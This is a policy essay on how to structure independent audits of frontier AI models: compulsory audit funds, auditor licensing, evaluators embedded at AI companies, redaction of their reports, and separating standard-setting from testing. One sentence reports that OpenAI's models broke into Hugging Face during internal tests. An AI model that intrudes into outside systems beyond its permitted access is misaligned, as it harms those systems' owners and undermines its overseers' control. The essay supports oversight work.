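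A developer can get a dangerous model passed by trying several auditors, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a competent auditor has a 20% chance of missing the model's dangerous flaw. If a fund assigns one auditor, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can hire five auditors in turn and publish only the best result, the chance that at least one passes the model is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. Dishonest auditors would make this worse. Licensing alone prevents neither repeated hiring nor dishonesty, since all five auditors could be licensed.

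Kalkar and colleagues' plan would take this choice away from the developer. The law would require companies to pay into a fund, and the fund's administrator would choose and pay the auditor. In a similar way, American companies already fund the board that oversees their financial auditors, and drug makers pay fees toward the government's review of their medicines. Under the plan, auditors could not sell advice to the companies they check. The body that licenses them would re-examine some of their audits, chosen at random, because of a complaint, or because a lot depends on them.

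An audit would begin with a written plan naming the version of the model, the methods and the evidence the auditor needs. If the developer refused to provide some of that evidence, an arbitrator would settle the dispute. The auditor could also report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding evidence. Afterwards the developer could correct faults or dispute the findings, and the auditor would test again. The licensing body would get the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limits.

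This plan deals with most of the faults in the Gujarat audits, but it needs a licensing body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator, panels for technical disputes, a standards body and institutions to confirm that the tests measure what they should. That may be too much for a handful of frontier developers, and a developer could use every stage of appeal to delay a bad result. The plan makes more sense if the auditors eventually check thousands of companies that use AI, as Kalkar and colleagues want. They argue that present laws concentrate on catastrophic risks, which suits the developers' priorities, and neglect more common harms. In their example, a model may need no outside audit when it helps draft emails, but may need one when an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

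The shortage of auditors is harder to fix than the rules. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them share social circles and ideas about risk with staff at the companies they would be judging. The work has no recognised qualification yet. The licensing body could check an auditor's expertise, finances and procedures now, and add approved test methods as researchers validate them. Early licences would therefore be better evidence of an auditor's competence and independence than of the quality of its tests.

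Auditing every six months is also too infrequent for AI models. A finding applies to one version of a model in stated conditions, and OpenAI released at least three frontier models in 2026, so people could be using a new model for months before an auditor examined it. Twice-yearly audits would suit a company's security and procedures better than its models, which need a test at each release.

The federal draft would make CAISI the main licensing authority for frontier auditors. The institute would no longer have to persuade developers to cooperate, because it would have power over the auditors. But officials could still dismiss its director, and could presumably also press it to withhold a licence from an auditor they disliked. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the licensing body from political changes and government pay limits, perhaps by putting it outside government.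 The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Small firms might refuse the work without this protection, but it would leave people harmed by a careless auditor with little legal recourse.

Another question is what happens after a failed audit. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This high threshold would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it would also leave an auditor's other findings without legal consequence.

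### Evaluators at a desk inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to their own employees' access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would get this access and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

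OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and can ask evaluators to delay publication, but it can't impose a delay. Even so, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may not feel free to refuse.

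The main advantage of having someone work inside the company is time. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas someone on site can follow a model through training, read internal documents and talk to the engineers who are worried about it. This could reveal problems that no test of a finished model would find, and it need not delay the launch.

The position also depends heavily on the developer's consent. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can compel the bank to let them in. Kalkar and colleagues warn that if embedding becomes normal, outside evaluation may come to mean answering the questions developers find useful. They also report early tensions over publication. Redaction has already caused one public dispute, over passages of METR's report that Anthropic withheld from a British parliamentary committee.

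A simple way to reduce the problem would be to let the company propose redactions but have somebody else with clearance to read the whole report, such as an AI safety institute, decide on them. That body would also publish how many passages it removed and why. Readers still wouldn't see the trade secrets, but they would know that the company had not cut a passage merely because it was embarrassing.

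### Keeping the standard-writer away from the test

Under Hassabis's proposal, the same organisation would define a frontier model, write the tests and help to run them, so it would be unlikely to notice if a test was poor. Nguyen and colleagues would separate specifications, shared testing tools and evaluation, each with its own structure and funding. Neutral sources, with no contribution from any AI company, would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for the testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

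The split limits industry's money to where it can do the least harm, since a shared computing system for running tests does not decide who passes. But companies could still influence the specifications without funding them. The people writing the specifications would need to ask developers how their models work, and a company could mislead them. To check what companies told them, they would need access to the evaluators' raw test results.

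The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds a similar fault inside government. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and also decides which models have reached it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. The article proposes adding federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term technical work for a government sponsor and have secure buildings and staff who can handle secrets. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision.

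This looks like the easiest way to get a second opinion on classified tests, which licensed private auditors would struggle to provide. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that it would take extra time and resources but considers this manageable, because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. However, relying on those contracts for income would leave an assessor poorly protected against pressure from the Pentagon, though well protected against pressure from OpenAI. Politics did the American institute more visible harm than industry did in 2026, so protection from political pressure would have mattered more that year.

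### Protecting each feature, and what it would cost

Embedded evaluators improve risk coverage the most, at least for dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so a review starting 30 days before a launch could have come too late. Embedding is cheap and quick, but evaluators can examine only what the company allows. Licensed auditors working to a public standard are more likely to address harms such as discrimination in hiring, though each use of a model would need its own tests and probably months of work.

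Only the second stage of Hassabis's proposal, or the agency that Amodei prefers, would require a model to meet a level that its developer had not chosen. That level would be more credible if the neutral specification-writers set it. A level set wrongly could keep a useful model off the market by being too strict or give a dangerous one official approval by being too lax.

Checking would be most reliable if an auditor assigned through a compulsory fund had the access that METR has at Anthropic. Without that access, an independent auditor may not know what to look for. The fund would be a modest expense for the industry. AISI costs roughly $85 million a year, and if the six companies that signed the accord split that sum equally, each would pay about $14 million. That is less than 3% of revenue even for a company that only just met California's $500 million revenue threshold. Time is a tighter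 constraint than money, because a newly assigned auditor would have to learn a developer's systems, and a 30-day review leaves little room for that. Assignments lasting two or three years would help, at some risk of the auditor and the developer becoming too friendly.

The licensed auditors' public statement would protect disclosure best, because the company could not prevent it. METR may publish more detail, but only about companies that have given it access. Removing dangerous information from a compulsory statement might delay it by a few days, which is short compared with the time the tests take.

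A private body can impose serious consequences for failure only if a law backs it. Amodei's agency could block a dangerous model immediately, but it might also block a safe one because of an unreliable test. Hassabis would wait until the tests had proved reliable, which is reasonable, but he sets no date, and developers who helped write the tests could keep finding faults in them for years. The EU faced the same problem when it postponed its high-risk rules, and its legislators chose fixed dates rather than waiting for the standards to be ready. Congress could likewise make passing the tests compulsory after, say, two years, which would give developers a reason to help finish them.
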